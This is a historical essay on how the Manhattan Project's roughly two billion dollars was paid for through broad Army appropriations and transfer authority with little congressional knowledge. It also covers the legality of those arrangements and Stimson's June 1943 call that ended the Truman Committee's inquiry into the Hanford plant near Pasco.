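# Hidden Funding and Congressional Oversight of the Manhattan Project

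## How Congress controls spending, and what the bomb project was

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It cost about two billion dollars between 1940 and 1945. An appropriation is a law by which Congress lets an agency spend a stated sum for a stated purpose, and most of the project's money came from Army appropriations that never mentioned a bomb. Officials told a few legislators what the money was for and turned away others who asked. Harry Truman, who chaired a Senate committee on waste in the defense program from 1941 to 1944, got his first full briefing on the project thirteen days after becoming president.

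The episode is a hard case for congressional oversight, the work of finding out what the executive branch does and spends, and correcting it. It also bears on the newer question of whether a government could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of human intellectual work, in the same secrecy. Whether the wartime officials broke the rules or only used the leeway in them depends on the rules in 1940, which left a lot of leeway.

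### The power of the purse

Article I, section 9 of the Constitution, reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Power of the Purse*, allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". The same sentence requires the government to publish, "from time to time", a regular account of what it takes in and spends.

George Mason of Virginia proposed the second half of the clause in the final days of the 1787 convention, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 74*. The Supreme Court justice Joseph Story wrote in *Commentaries on the Constitution* that the whole clause aimed for "regularity, punctuality, and fidelity" in paying out public money. But it requires an account only "from time to time", without specifying an interval or how much detail the account must give. An account can list every dollar under a heading such as "Engineer Service,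 Army" without showing what the money bought.

*Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020) attributes the strength of Congress's control over spending to its monopoly. English kings before 1688 could spend their hereditary revenues more or less as they liked, while an American president has no revenue of his own. An appropriation is a permission to spend, and no cash changes hands when Congress votes for one. It does not set aside "any particular pile of coin or roll of notes", as a federal court put it in 1880. An official can therefore hide spending through the choice of which appropriation to charge, and the question is whether that appropriation covers the bill.

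### The path of an Army bill

An Army funding request began as estimates in the War Department, which ran the Army until 1947. Statutes of the 1840s and 1850s, collected in *Title XLI Appropriations* of the Revised Statutes (the federal code of the 1870s), required a department head to separate conjecture from figures based on actual information. He had to give Congress full plans and a detailed estimate of the whole cost for a new public work, and "minute and full explanations" for any unusual new item. From 1921, the estimates also went through the Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, before Congress saw them.

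In the House, the request went to the Appropriations Committee, which had held jurisdiction over all appropriations since 1920 and had subcommittees that matched the executive departments, as the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Subcommittee Structure* explains. The subcommittee for the War Department heard generals and civilian officials in closed hearings, where witnesses could ask to go off the record, and later published a transcript. The transcript for fiscal year 1945, the House Appropriations Committee's *War Department. Military establishment appropriation bill* (1944), was 649 pages long, and the Superintendent of Documents sold copies.

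The committee then sent a bill and a written report to the House floor. After the House vote, the Senate went through its own committee and floor stages, the two chambers settled their differences, and the president signed the bill. A handful of people did most of the scrutiny, so anyone who wanted to let a few members in on a secret, or to steer money past all of them, had few people to consider. In *Congress and the Army*, Huzar (1943) studied the Army's appropriations for fiscal years 1934 through 1943 and found that the House subcommittee largely held control. The full committee usually reviewed the subcommittee's recommendations "only sketchily and hastily", and the Senate committee mostly heard appeals against the House's decisions.

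The size of wartime spending made oversight harder still. Time's *I Have a Right to Ask*, a wartime news report, describes senators giving the Army "a quick combing-over" before voting it $71 billion. Harry Byrd of Virginia called war spending extravagant and wasteful, and Truman complained of tremendous sums thrown away. The bomb's entire cost over five years was less than 3 percent of that one bill.

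After making payments, Army disbursing officers sent their vouchers to the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, headed by the Comptroller General. Its staff checked the payments against the appropriations that the Army had charged. An officer who had paid from the wrong appropriation could owe the money himself.

### What a lump sum allows

The auditors' basic test was an 1809 law that requires agencies to spend each sum only on the purposes for which Congress appropriated it. A companion law of 1870 barred departments from spending, or signing contracts for, more than Congress had appropriated. *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2017), the manual of the audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), quotes a Treasury comptroller who said in 1898 that any disbursing officer who disregards the 1809 law does so "at his peril".

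A department violates the rule if it charges a legitimate cost to the wrong appropriation, even when it does so for convenience and intends to correct the accounts later; GAO cites decisions on this from 1934 and 1939. A department also may not transfer money between appropriations unless a statute allows it. In decisions of the 1990s, GAO added that informal congressional approval of an unauthorized transfer has no legal force, so a committee chairman's approval would not make the transfer legal.

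These rules restrict spending more when Congress words an appropriation narrowly. GAO gives the words their ordinary meaning, so money for the "replacement" of damaged state roads could not pay for widening them. But a 1927 decision also allowed expenses "necessary or proper or incident" to the stated object, as long as Congress had not forbidden them or covered them more specifically elsewhere. A broadly worded appropriation could therefore pay for many things it did not name.

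Congress worded appropriations more broadly as the government grew. In the budget for 1905, it gave the Justice Department a separate $3,000 for stationery. A century later, it gave the department $124.1 million for administrative expenses as a single sum. The later one is a lump-sum appropriation, which GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006) defines as one available for more than one specific object. The department chooses the particular projects. Its own estimates and the committee reports do not legally bind it unless Congress puts the restriction into the appropriation act or another statute.

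Departments keep their word mostly for political reasons. A department will ask for more money within the year, and a committee that feels deceived can cut the sum or itemize it. GAO presents this as a real safeguard, and in ordinary times it probably is one, but it works only if the committee finds out that the department broke its word.

Legislators at the time knew that an appropriation could leave the president free to decide how to spend the money. In 1935 Senator Arthur Vandenberg objected to that freedom in a $4.88 billion appropriation and proposed a two-section substitute. The first section gave the money to the president "to use as he pleases", and the second read, "Anybody who does not like it is fined $1,000."

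In the Army's appropriation for fiscal year 1943, Congress set detailed limits on small expenses but defined some much larger ones loosely. The U.S. Congress' *An Act Making appropriations for the Military Establishment* (1942), which became law on July 2, limited the Army's use of butter substitutes, capped the price of a medium-weight passenger car at $1,400 and allowed no more than $15 a month for stabling an animal. It also provided $3.3 billion for "Engineer Service, Army", to be accounted for as one fund. About $2.1 billion of that was for building at military posts, which included airfields, fortifications and "other facilities required for military use". That last phrase could plausibly cover a uranium factory.

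The same act let the War Department move up to 10 percent of any of its appropriations into another, provided that the receiving appropriation grew by no more than 10 percent. This required the budget director's approval but no further action by Congress. Ten percent of the Engineer Service appropriation alone was about $331 million. Two years later, *An Act Making appropriations for the Military Establishment* (1944) made "Expediting Production", an account that paid much of the bomb's cost, available for any purpose the Secretary of War thought desirable for speeding up military production.

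### Secret money before the bomb

Congress had knowingly approved money for secret spending almost from the start. George Washington asked for a fund for foreign missions and intelligence in his first annual message, and Congress agreed in 1790 with James Madison's support, according to Teaching American History's *First Annual Message to Congress*. The act *providing the means of intercourse between the United States and foreign nations* let the president draw up to $40,000 a year. He had to report the total but did not have to itemize spending that he thought it "advisable not to specify", according to the act as quoted in the Raab Collection's *Thomas Jefferson*, a document dealer's page. The paperwork could be brief. For example, the Papers of the War Department's *Certificate of the President* records $500 credited to James Ross in December 1799, "applied to secret services".

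In April 1846, the House asked President James Polk for an account of certificate payments made since March 1841, with receipts and the names of the people paid. Polk refused. In his message, which Hinds reprints in *Prerogatives of the House as to Foreign Relations*, he argued that a nation must sometimes incur expenses "the very object of which would be defeated by publicity". An informant, for example, will not work for a government that publishes his name. Polk wrote that Congress had accepted this need for secrecy when it created the fund, and that he was following its law.

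Polk also conceded that if the House suspected misuse of public money and opened an inquiry, its power "would penetrate into the most secret recesses of the Executive Departments". By his account, then, the president could withhold the receipts from the House unless it was investigating wrongdoing.

These funds involved little secrecy by later standards. Congress knew that the money existed and roughly what it was for, had set its size, and had agreed not to see the details. The Army had a similar wartime fund. Under "Contingencies of the Army," the 1942 act gave the Secretary of War $11.3 million to spend if he certified that the payments served confidential military purposes, and the government's accounting officers had to accept his certificate. Congress raised the sum to $24 million for fiscal 1945. The 1942 sum was about half of one percent of the bomb's cost, so a project of that size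 needed either a far larger secret fund, which Congress would have had to approve, or money from the ordinary lump sums.

### The bomb project

On October 11, 1939, the economist Alexander Sachs brought President Franklin Roosevelt a letter in which Albert Einstein warned that uranium might yield "extremely powerful bombs" and that Germany seemed to be pursuing them. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), a Department of Energy history, Roosevelt was noncommittal at this first meeting and worried about finding the funds. Sachs won him over at breakfast the next day. Roosevelt set up a committee to study uranium and continued to approve the project's broad plans until he died in April 1945.

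Civilian scientists ran the bomb project at first. Vannevar Bush headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the wartime research agency, where the bomb was code-named S-1. The physicist Henry Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account published in August 1945, that Bush's deputy James Conant announced an "all out" effort to the S-1 scientists on December 6, 1941, the day before Pearl Harbor. Ten days later Bush took his plans to a small policy group. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Vice President Henry Wallace attended, and an official from the Budget Bureau sat in. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, belonged to the group but missed the meeting.

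Bush told them that the next phase, up to pilot plants, would cost four or five million dollars. By May 1942 Conant was looking at five ways of making bomb material, all about equally promising, and estimated that pushing them to production would mean committing $500 million.

According to *The Manhattan Project*, the need for security favored having one of the armed services build plants on that scale, and the Army Corps of Engineers had the construction experience. Bush negotiated a split of the proposed 1943 budget that gave the Corps $54 million and left S-1 about $30 million for university research and pilot plants. The Corps established the Manhattan District in August 1942. In September, Stimson put Brigadier General Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the Army's side. By May 1943 the Army had also taken over the OSRD's research contracts.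 Robert Patterson, a former federal judge, ran the Army's purchasing as Under Secretary of War.

The District had three main sites. At the Clinton Engineer Works in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, huge plants separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium, the other usable material. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. At its peak in 1944 the project employed about 130,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making.

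The project's leaders wanted secrecy chiefly because they thought they were in a race with Germany. In June 1942 Bush, Conant and Major General Wilhelm Styer, whom Marshall had assigned to follow the work, reasoned that if four separate methods all looked workable to good scientists, an enemy with enough time could succeed too. The United States therefore had reason to hide its heavy investment in a bomb as well as the technical details. The Army labeled the work "Development of Substitute Materials", and Smyth admits that wartime records often left out plutonium and even the bomb itself. Gosling writes that German scientists made little progress toward a weapon during the war, but the Allies had no good evidence of that until an intelligence mission in 1944.

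Congress could hear witnesses in private, so keeping the secret from Germany did not strictly require keeping it from Congress. But the normal process for approving spending produced detailed estimates, a printed bill and a transcript sold to the public, and an honest entry for an atomic bomb in any of these would have revealed the project. Bush's circle had brought in the Budget Bureau by December 1941. Smyth lists the members of successive committees in the years that followed, and none of them is a legislator.

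## 1940 to 1943: paying for the bomb without asking Congress for it

The first government money for uranium research was $6,000, too little to need hiding. The committee Roosevelt set up after Sachs's visit reported on November 1, 1939. According to Smyth, it mentioned an atomic bomb as a possibility and recommended that the government acquire four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The Army and Navy provided the $6,000 for materials, which Gosling dates to February 1940. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, physicists at Columbia University, spent most of it on graphite. They hoped graphite would slow neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms, enough to sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium.

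The work stayed small for the next year and a half. A new civilian research committee absorbed the uranium group in June 1940. A year later, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) took over and paid university laboratories by contract. In July 1941 Lyman Briggs, who chaired the uranium group, proposed spending $167,000 on its research.

British physicists had meanwhile concluded that a bomb would work. Bush took their findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Wallace on October 9, 1941, and Roosevelt agreed to speed up the American work. He also said he would find the money, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

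In November, a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton estimated that separating enough of the rare form of uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million, according to Gosling, at least 300 times what Briggs had proposed in July. Bush forwarded the findings on November 27. Roosevelt replied on January 19, 1942, with a handwritten note advising Bush to keep the report in his own safe. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* describes the note as a tentative go-ahead.

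### The Army's construction money

The fiscal 1943 budget that Bush had split between the Army and the OSRD came to $85 million, plus $5 million for contingencies. Roosevelt approved it on June 17, 1942.

The engineers who had to build the plants thought $90 million was far too little. Colonel James Marshall, who ran the Manhattan District before Groves, later said that he had never heard of atomic fission but knew that for that sum "you could not build much of a plant, much less four of them". His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, had just built a single TNT plant in Pennsylvania for $128 million.

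The sum was also small by the standards of the wartime Corps of Engineers, which made it easy to hide. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Marshall recalled that his previous post, a regional engineer district based in Syracuse, New York, was handling about $250 million of work when he left. Groves was then helping to run all Army construction, and he wrote in his memoir that he had expected the bomb to cost less than $100 million altogether. Isegoria's blog post *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025) reprints the passage and takes its title from his comparison with a normal week of Army construction.

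The project did not need its own appropriation because its $85 million cost was less than the Army spent on construction in a week. The fiscal 1943 act had just given the Army $3.3 billion for "Engineer Service, Army", and the project's cost was less than 3 percent of that.

### The December 1942 plan

By the end of the year the bomb was becoming too expensive for this arrangement. On December 15 the small committee that oversaw the project, chaired by Bush and including Groves, sent a progress report to Wallace, Stimson and General Marshall, the chief of staff. Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) said the whole program would cost "of the order of $400,000,000", but warned that nobody could yet estimate the exact amount, "even approximately".

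The engineers' rough estimates for the plants were as follows:

- $150 million for a gaseous diffusion plant, which would separate uranium by pumping it as a gas through thousands of porous barriers
- $100 million for reactors to make plutonium
- $20 million for plants to make heavy water, a substance useful in some reactors
- $10 million for a small electromagnetic plant, which would separate uranium with magnets and which the committee expected to enlarge

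These add up to $280 million. The other $120 million or so had to cover raw materials, operating the plants and everything else.

Bush gave two reasons why the estimate had risen since June. Physicists now thought that an efficient bomb would need about 25 kilograms of material instead of 5 to 10, so the plants had to be bigger. The committee had also hoped to narrow four production methods to one or two within six months, but three were still under consideration.

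The Army had so far supplied $85 million from construction funds under the Chief of Engineers. The June plan had also totaled $85 million, but had split it between Army construction and OSRD research. Bush did not explain whether the Army had gone well past its $54 million share or was now paying costs that the plan had assigned to the OSRD.

That left $315 million to find. Bush recommended that the president include at least that much "in his estimates to Congress" early in 1943. He therefore expected Congress to vote on the money, but he said nothing about telling Congress what it was for.

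Construction could not wait for the vote, and Bush saw two ways to pay for it in the meantime. One was for Roosevelt to supply money from funds under his own control. In July, Congress had voted an emergency fund that the president could spend on national defense without regard to the usual laws on government spending (Congress, 1942). He could use it only for purposes for which Congress had already appropriated or authorized money.

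The alternative was to let the Chief of Engineers sign contracts for more money than he had. The formal recommendations included only this method, under which he could make payments "from any funds under his control" and reimburse those funds once the new money arrived.

Wallace, Stimson and Marshall approved the report, and Roosevelt approved it on December 28. Gosling says Roosevelt approved $500 million, $100 million more than Bush's estimate. The planned enlargement of the electromagnetic plant might explain some of the difference, but both figures were far below the final cost.

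### Which headings paid

The clearest account of where the money came from is a memo that Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, wrote to Stimson on February 25, 1945. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) called it "a constant problem" to get the money from Congress while protecting the secret. He wrote that the money came from appropriations to the Corps of Engineers and from "Expediting Production", which he supervised himself.

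Both headings were large and paid for a great deal of ordinary war work. The New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson spent months looking into how Congress came to fund the bomb. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, she says that early on, officials would get money for the Corps and spend some of it on whatever Los Alamos needed, though she does not know exactly how they were able to do this.

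Most of the funding probably needed no special maneuver. The Manhattan District was part of the Corps of Engineers, and the Chief of Engineers gave it construction money from an appropriation that Congress had already voted for Army construction. Other engineer districts were named after their headquarters cities, and Groves helped choose "Manhattan" to match because he thought "Development of Substitute Materials" would attract attention. Unlike the others, this district had no geographic boundaries, but its name in a list of Army accounts did not reveal its purpose.

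Moving money from one heading to another took an extra step, but the 10 percent rule in the fiscal 1943 act required only the budget director's approval. The Budget Bureau already knew about the project, so people who knew the secret could handle the whole transaction. The rule also capped transfers, which may be why Patterson asked a House subcommittee in February 1945 for permission to move more money into "Expediting Production".

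Patterson's memo also suggests that some members of Congress knew something about what they were funding. He wrote that "from time to time", when the War Department asked for new appropriations, he and General Marshall had told the House's military subcommittee about the project "in a general way". In closed, off-the-record sessions, they had explained that the large requests for the Corps and for "Expediting Production" were partly due to the project. Patterson gave no dates for these sessions, so they may all have come after 1943.

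### Contracts and contractors

Section 3709 of the Revised Statutes normally required the government to advertise for bids before it bought anything. An accurate advertisement for a uranium separation plant would have revealed what the Army was building. Congress had already dropped the requirement for much of the war effort to save time. The First War Powers Act of December 1941 let the president authorize war agencies to make contracts, and to pay contractors in advance, without regard to the ordinary contracting laws. Roosevelt gave the War Department that authority that month. Congress also specifically exempted the president's emergency fund from section 3709.

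Army officers could therefore choose a company and negotiate with it in private. They usually agreed to cover the company's costs and pay a fixed fee. A fixed price made little sense for plants that nobody had designed yet, and the 1941 act prohibited fees set as a percentage of cost, which would have rewarded waste. Tennessee Eastman, which ran the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, received $22,500 a month plus $7,500 for each of the first seven "racetracks", the large ovals of magnets used to separate uranium isotopes. The chemical company DuPont, which built and ran the Hanford reactors, took a fee of one dollar.

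Contractors also wanted protection from risks that no insurer would have covered. Bush's report mentioned a very slight chance of an accident that would destroy all life over a large area. He thought it more likely that people would claim injuries many years later, when the company would find the claims hard to disprove. He recommended that the government pay for all the work, defend any lawsuits and cover every loss "from any cause whatsoever", with no upper limit.

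Buying materials could also attract notice, because the project competed with the rest of the war effort for steel, copper and machinery, which wartime agencies rationed by priority rating. In 1942 the Army gave the project a rating of AA-3, the same as Nichols's TNT plant. The Manhattan District's *Priorities Program*, part of the project's internal history, explains that officials kept the project's rating in line with other war construction to avoid drawing undue attention.

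One of the project's largest inputs required little money from the Army's appropriations. The magnets at Oak Ridge needed huge amounts of copper, which was scarce, so the District borrowed silver from the Treasury and used it as the conductor instead. The loan eventually reached about 14,700 tons. The Army paid to have the silver made into coils and guarded, but it did not have to buy the metal.

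### One dollar at Oak Ridge

In July 1942, Congress voted $3.3 billion for Engineer Service. The War Department controlled that money through the Chief of Engineers, who assigned some of it to the Manhattan District. The District hired Stone & Webster, a large engineering firm, to build the electromagnetic plant, and in the spring of 1943 some of the money was paying carpenters' wages there.

Stone & Webster paid the carpenter, who probably did not know that the building would be used to separate uranium, and billed the District for the cost. District officers checked the bill against the contract, and an Army disbursing officer repaid the firm and then sent the voucher to the General Accounting Office. The paperwork had to identify the contractor, the amount and the appropriation, and show that the government owed the money, but it did not have to include the building's purpose.

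Each person who handled the money needed to know only a little about the project. The disbursing officer needed a valid contract and the right appropriation heading. The contract had to describe the work, but it could do so by describing a building.

### What the auditors saw

The General Accounting Office had the legal power to find out more. According to *General Accounting Office*, an official description of its duties, it had access to departments' books and had to report every illegal payment or contract to Congress. It also had to investigate if either house, or a committee with authority over spending, ordered it to.

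The auditors had no duty to tell Congress about spending that was legal but surprising. If an auditor decided that a factory in Tennessee was a proper charge to Army construction money, he could approve the voucher and had nothing to report. The auditors could therefore do their job without revealing the secret.

GAO's audit methods did not encourage wider questions either. In GAO's *Interview With Ted B. Westfall*, recorded in 1987, the interviewer Henry Eschwege described the agency's work before its postwar reforms as "basically an auditing of vouchers". Checking vouchers can catch a contractor who bills twice for the same lumber, but it is much less likely to lead anyone to ask why the Army is building three different kinds of uranium plant at once. GAO's *Working for Good Government Since 1921* credits Lindsay Warren, the Comptroller General from 1940, with good relations with Congress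 and a wish to make audits more useful, but he introduced broader audits only after the war.

The government's published accounts had the same limitation. *The Budget for Fiscal Year 1946* lists appropriations and spending by organization and appropriation title, so a reader could see how much the Army had spent under a given title but not that part of the money had gone to the bomb.

The Army kept a fuller record for itself. In late 1944 Groves commissioned a classified history, which grew to thirty-six volumes, including one on the project's fiscal procedures. The staff prepared only a handful of copies. The Department of Energy has now posted all the volumes on its *Manhattan District History* page, but parts of about a third of them are still classified.

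### How much it cost

Spending rose quickly after 1942. By the middle of 1944 it reached $100 million a month, according to Gosling, which was more than the original plan had budgeted for a full year. A year at that rate would have used over a third of an appropriation the size of the 1943 one for Engineer Service. The project was becoming too expensive to fund from other budgets, and in early 1944 the War Department asked congressional leaders for new money.

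| Date | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 | First purchase of materials |
| June 1942 | $85 million | Plan for fiscal 1943, without contingencies |
| December 1942 | $85 million | Army construction money supplied so far |
| Mid-1944 | $100 million a month | Rate of spending |
| February 1945 | $1.2 billion | Total spent so far, as Patterson reported it |
| October 1, 1945 | $1.845 billion | Total spent so far |
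| December 31, 1945 | $1.89 billion | Total spent so far |
| December 31, 1946 | $2.191 billion | Total when the Army handed the project over |

Published totals differ mostly because they use different cut-off dates. The $1.9 billion figure covers spending to the end of 1945. Truman used the round number of $2 billion when he announced the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, though the Army had spent a little less by then. The $2.2 billion figure runs to the end of 1946, just before the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over. Gosling gives $2.2 billion as the amount spent "by the end of the war", but the running totals show that the Army spent roughly $350 million of it after October 1, 1945, when the war was already over.

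Spending to the end of 1945, by site and purpose, was as follows. The amounts are rounded, so they do not add up exactly.

| Site or purpose | Cost (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | $1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | $390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | $103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | $74 | 4% |
| Research and development | $70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 | 1% |
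| **Total** | **$1,890** | **100%** |

Oak Ridge alone cost almost three times Bush's estimate for the entire program. Los Alamos, where scientists designed and assembled the weapons, accounted for only about 4 percent of the program's spending. The great majority of the money went to building and running factories and towns for their workers. This looked much like other wartime industry, both from the outside and in the accounts.

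### Was it legal?

In Statecraft's interview, Edmondson describes officials siphoning off money that was "technically" supposed to go to other things. If that were literally true, the officials would have broken the 1809 law that limits each appropriation to its stated purpose. I think the description is too harsh for most of the money.

Whether an appropriation can legally pay for something depends on its wording, and the wording here was very broad. Engineer Service covered "other facilities required for military use", a phrase that fairly easily includes a plant making material for a weapon, along with the roads and houses around it. "Expediting Production", as Congress worded it in 1944, let the Secretary of War choose the purposes, and Stimson had personally approved the bomb program. Congress had attached no condition that ruled out a new kind of weapon. The War Department was also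 not legally bound by its estimates, so it could build things it had never described in them.

Research is harder to fit under a construction heading. By May 1943 the Army was paying for physics research at several universities, including physicists' salaries. It could have relied on the 1927 decision that allowed expenses "necessary or proper or incident" to the stated purpose, since nobody could design the plants without the research. That argument works better for reactor experiments than for the design of the bomb. But Los Alamos and the research contracts together made up less than 8 percent of the cost, and "Expediting Production" could plausibly have covered them.

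The arrangement of December 1942 is more doubtful. Bush wanted the Chief of Engineers to pay the project's bills from "any funds under his control" and reimburse those funds later. The Corps also built flood defenses, some of them through Marshall's old district in Syracuse. Congress funded flood control separately, and that money could not lawfully pay for a uranium plant. The decisions of 1934 and 1939 ruled out charging the wrong appropriation even temporarily. If the Chief of Engineers had used flood money, he would have broken the law, even with the president's approval. Bush was only asking for permission in his report, so it is not evidence that the Chief of Engineers ever did this.

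Bush also wanted contracts that went beyond "available funds". If he meant the whole Engineer Service appropriation, for which Congress had voted billions, the contracts would have broken the 1870 law against committing more than Congress had appropriated. If he meant only the $85 million set aside for the project, they might still have fitted within that appropriation and been legal.

The unlimited promise to cover contractors' losses raises the same difficulty more acutely, because no appropriation is large enough for an unlimited debt. The First War Powers Act offered some legal protection by setting aside the ordinary laws on making contracts, which is probably why Bush asked for the president's authorization. It is debatable whether the act also set aside the 1870 law, which concerns the size of appropriations as much as the making of contracts. The act did not clearly affect the 1809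 law.

The best legal case against the War Department may concern what it told Congress beforehand. The nineteenth-century statutes on estimates required full plans and detailed costs, and if they still applied in wartime, a few general remarks in an off-the-record session did not satisfy them. The officials had rough estimates to give, since Bush had priced the program plant by plant in a December 1942 report addressed to the vice president, the Secretary of War and the chief of staff.

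## 1943 to early 1944: the Truman Committee asks and is turned away

The War Department had not given Congress plans or costs for the bomb plants, so legislators could check the spending only if they noticed something odd and asked about it. In 1943 the Truman Committee had more practice at this than anyone else in Congress.

### How the committee worked

Early in 1941, after hearing stories of mismanagement by defense contractors, Senator Harry Truman of Missouri made a 10,000-mile tour of military bases. He found contractors collecting a fixed profit, according to *The Truman Committee*, a short official history by the U.S. Senate. On March 1 the Senate created a special committee, chaired by Truman, to investigate the defense program. The Army later used similar fixed-profit contracts at the bomb plants.

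The committee's first appropriation was $15,000. Walter Hehmeyer, an investigator who also dealt with the press, said more than half went to the chief counsel, Hugh Fulton, a former federal prosecutor (Fuchs, 1972, *Walter Hehmeyer Oral History Interview*). To make the rest last, the committee put staff on the payrolls of executive agencies, and Hehmeyer was officially employed by the Housing Administration. The committee later got enough money to pay its own staff and grew from seven senators to ten, but Hehmeyer remembered only about a dozen men and perhaps five women in its main office.

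Many investigations began with a complaint, often from a worker in a war plant. The staff summarized it in a letter to the responsible agency and asked for comments. If the complaint was right, the committee offered to help correct the problem, and the agency understood that the senators could go public if it did nothing. Hehmeyer called that possibility "always a kind of a threat". Most cases never reached a hearing because Truman preferred quiet corrections and did not want the committee to be known as "a common scold".

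The committee could also subpoena records, and did so even when a company said this would hurt the war effort. In *Robert L. Irvin Oral History Interview* (Fuchs, 1972), Irvin, another investigator, described a Pittsburgh steelworker who kept writing that the Carnegie-Illinois Steel Corporation was faking its records on steel for ships. The staff thought he sounded like a crank. Then one of Henry Kaiser's ships broke in two, and Kaiser blamed Carnegie-Illinois steel. Irvin flew to Pittsburgh, read the worker's evidence in the man's kitchen, and got into the mill by asking for a tour. After seeing that the company's records matched the worker's evidence, he served a subpoena. The company protested that it would have to shut the mill. Its parent, U.S. Steel, reached Truman while the investigators were still traveling home, but Truman refused to discuss the case until he had heard from them.

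Relations with the Army were difficult at first. Matthew Connelly, the chief investigator, recalled that both services resented the intrusion until they decided that refusing to cooperate was not in their interest (Hess, 1969, *Matthew J. Connelly Oral History Interview, November 28, 1967*). General Marshall then assigned an officer from his staff to work with the committee. Colonel Miles Knowles later took over, and Hehmeyer thought Knowles mostly wanted to ensure the committee "didn't get too much".

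### The plant near Pasco

The Army was building its plutonium plant at Hanford, near the small city of Pasco in Washington State. It could hide the plant's purpose but not the fact that it was taking people's land. A wartime planning document, *Basic Data on Land Acquisition Hanford Engineer Works*, cites the Second War Powers Act of March 1942, which let the Secretary of War buy or condemn any property needed for the war. The planners expected to close roads, schools and railroads where necessary to control the site. They cited the Army's appropriation act of July 1942 as the source of funds.

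Planners first estimated that the land would cost about $5.15 million, a little over 1 percent of what the Army had spent at Hanford by the end of 1945. But the site took in about 2,000 tracts, and many owners waited a long time to be paid. By March 1944 the Army had bought 683 tracts directly and paid for them, according to the War Department's *Hanford Engineer Works, Washington* (1944), a memo to General Brehon Somervell, who commanded the Army's supply services. The Army had gone to court to take about 1,200 more, nearly all in the summer of 1943, and had made final payments on only 110 of those.

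In his February 1945 memo to Stimson, Patterson wrote that members of Congress had learned "a good deal" about the project from their constituents. He thought this was bound to happen with 120,000 people on the payroll and an "air of mystery" about the work. The Army had also had trouble finding enough workers. Members had heard stories of great waste and expensive housing, which Patterson attributed to the usual talk about any large construction job. He also reported "growing restlessness and impatience" among members, who could find out nothing officially. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan had wanted to inspect the project in early 1944, but Patterson had talked him out of it for the time being.

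Some local leaders may have helped to contain the complaints. An abstract in the conference program *SOURCE 2026* describes research on informal cooperation between Hanford's managers and prominent politicians and judges in the region. The presenter argues that these politicians and judges had personal and professional reasons to help shield the site from Congress. Earlier scholars thought that secrecy and bad press about the land drove local politicians away from the project.

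The Truman Committee's first recorded question about Hanford concerned machinery, not land. Someone had told the staff that machinery was being moved from an unused plant in Minneapolis to the new one at Pasco. The staff did not understand why, and Rudolph Halley, one of Fulton's assistants, apparently sent the War Department one of the committee's usual letters.

### The call of June 17, 1943

Stimson answered by telephoning Truman. Michael Stoff printed an excerpt from the transcript in *Manhattan Project: A Documentary History* (1991), and a blog post, *Truman* (2005), reproduces it. The excerpt begins partway through the call, as Stimson turns to "a very different matter", the letter about the plant at Pasco. The transcriber spelled the letter writer's name "Hally".

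Stimson said that he was one of "two or three men in the whole world" who knew all about the plant, and that it was part of a very important secret development. Truman gave way at once, interrupting Stimson's next sentence to tell him "you won't have to say another word to me".

Truman then explained why the committee had written. He said the Minneapolis plant had been built "for a similar purpose" and his staff "just couldn't understand" why anyone would move its machinery to another plant for the same purpose. Before Stimson had finished replying, Truman said that if Stimson could assure him the plant had a specific purpose and thought it was all right, that was all he needed to know. Stimson replied that it was "not only for a specific purpose, but a unique purpose", and Truman repeated that he did not need to hear anything else.

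Truman had learned that the plant was secret and unlike any other, and that Stimson, the Secretary of War, was personally involved. Stimson did not tell him what it would make, how much it would cost or whether the president had approved it, and he never mentioned a weapon. He also greatly understated how many people knew what the plant was for. Roosevelt, Wallace, Marshall, Bush, Groves and the leading scientists all knew.

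Popular accounts make the exchange sound more like a request. The HISTORY.com article *FDR's secretary of war stifles Truman's inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (2009) says that Stimson politely asked Truman not to make inquiries, but in the printed excerpt Stimson never asks for anything. He says that the plant is secret, and Truman offers to stop. The article also says that Truman had asked the plant's managers to testify, but on the telephone he and Stimson discussed only a letter.

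Nobody ever answered the question about the machinery. Moving idle equipment to a plant that needed it might have saved money, or the government might have wasted a great deal on a Minneapolis factory it never used. Stimson could have found out which and told Truman without mentioning plutonium, but Truman withdrew the question before Stimson could try.

### How much Truman knew

Truman knew from June 1943 that a large secret project existed at Pasco, but he could have known that without having any idea that it involved a bomb. Historians usually treat him as ignorant of the bomb until Roosevelt died. *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (2025), a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post about the historian Alex Wellerstein's work, summarizes Wellerstein as holding that Truman "knew nothing about the atom bomb project" before he became president in April 1945. Taken literally, that is slightly too strong,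 because Truman already knew the Pasco project existed.

Hehmeyer remembered things very differently, telling Fuchs in 1969 that nearly everyone on the committee's staff had known the government was developing an atomic bomb. In his version, the committee received a complaint of mismanagement at Hanford and wrote to the War Department. General Marshall then came to see Truman and told him that the plant was "an atomic development". Hehmeyer believed Truman already knew this from the Senate Appropriations Committee, on which he also sat. The committee backed away at Marshall's direct request, which Hehmeyer said it did not normally do. When reporters asked what Hanford made, the staff told them "bubble gum".

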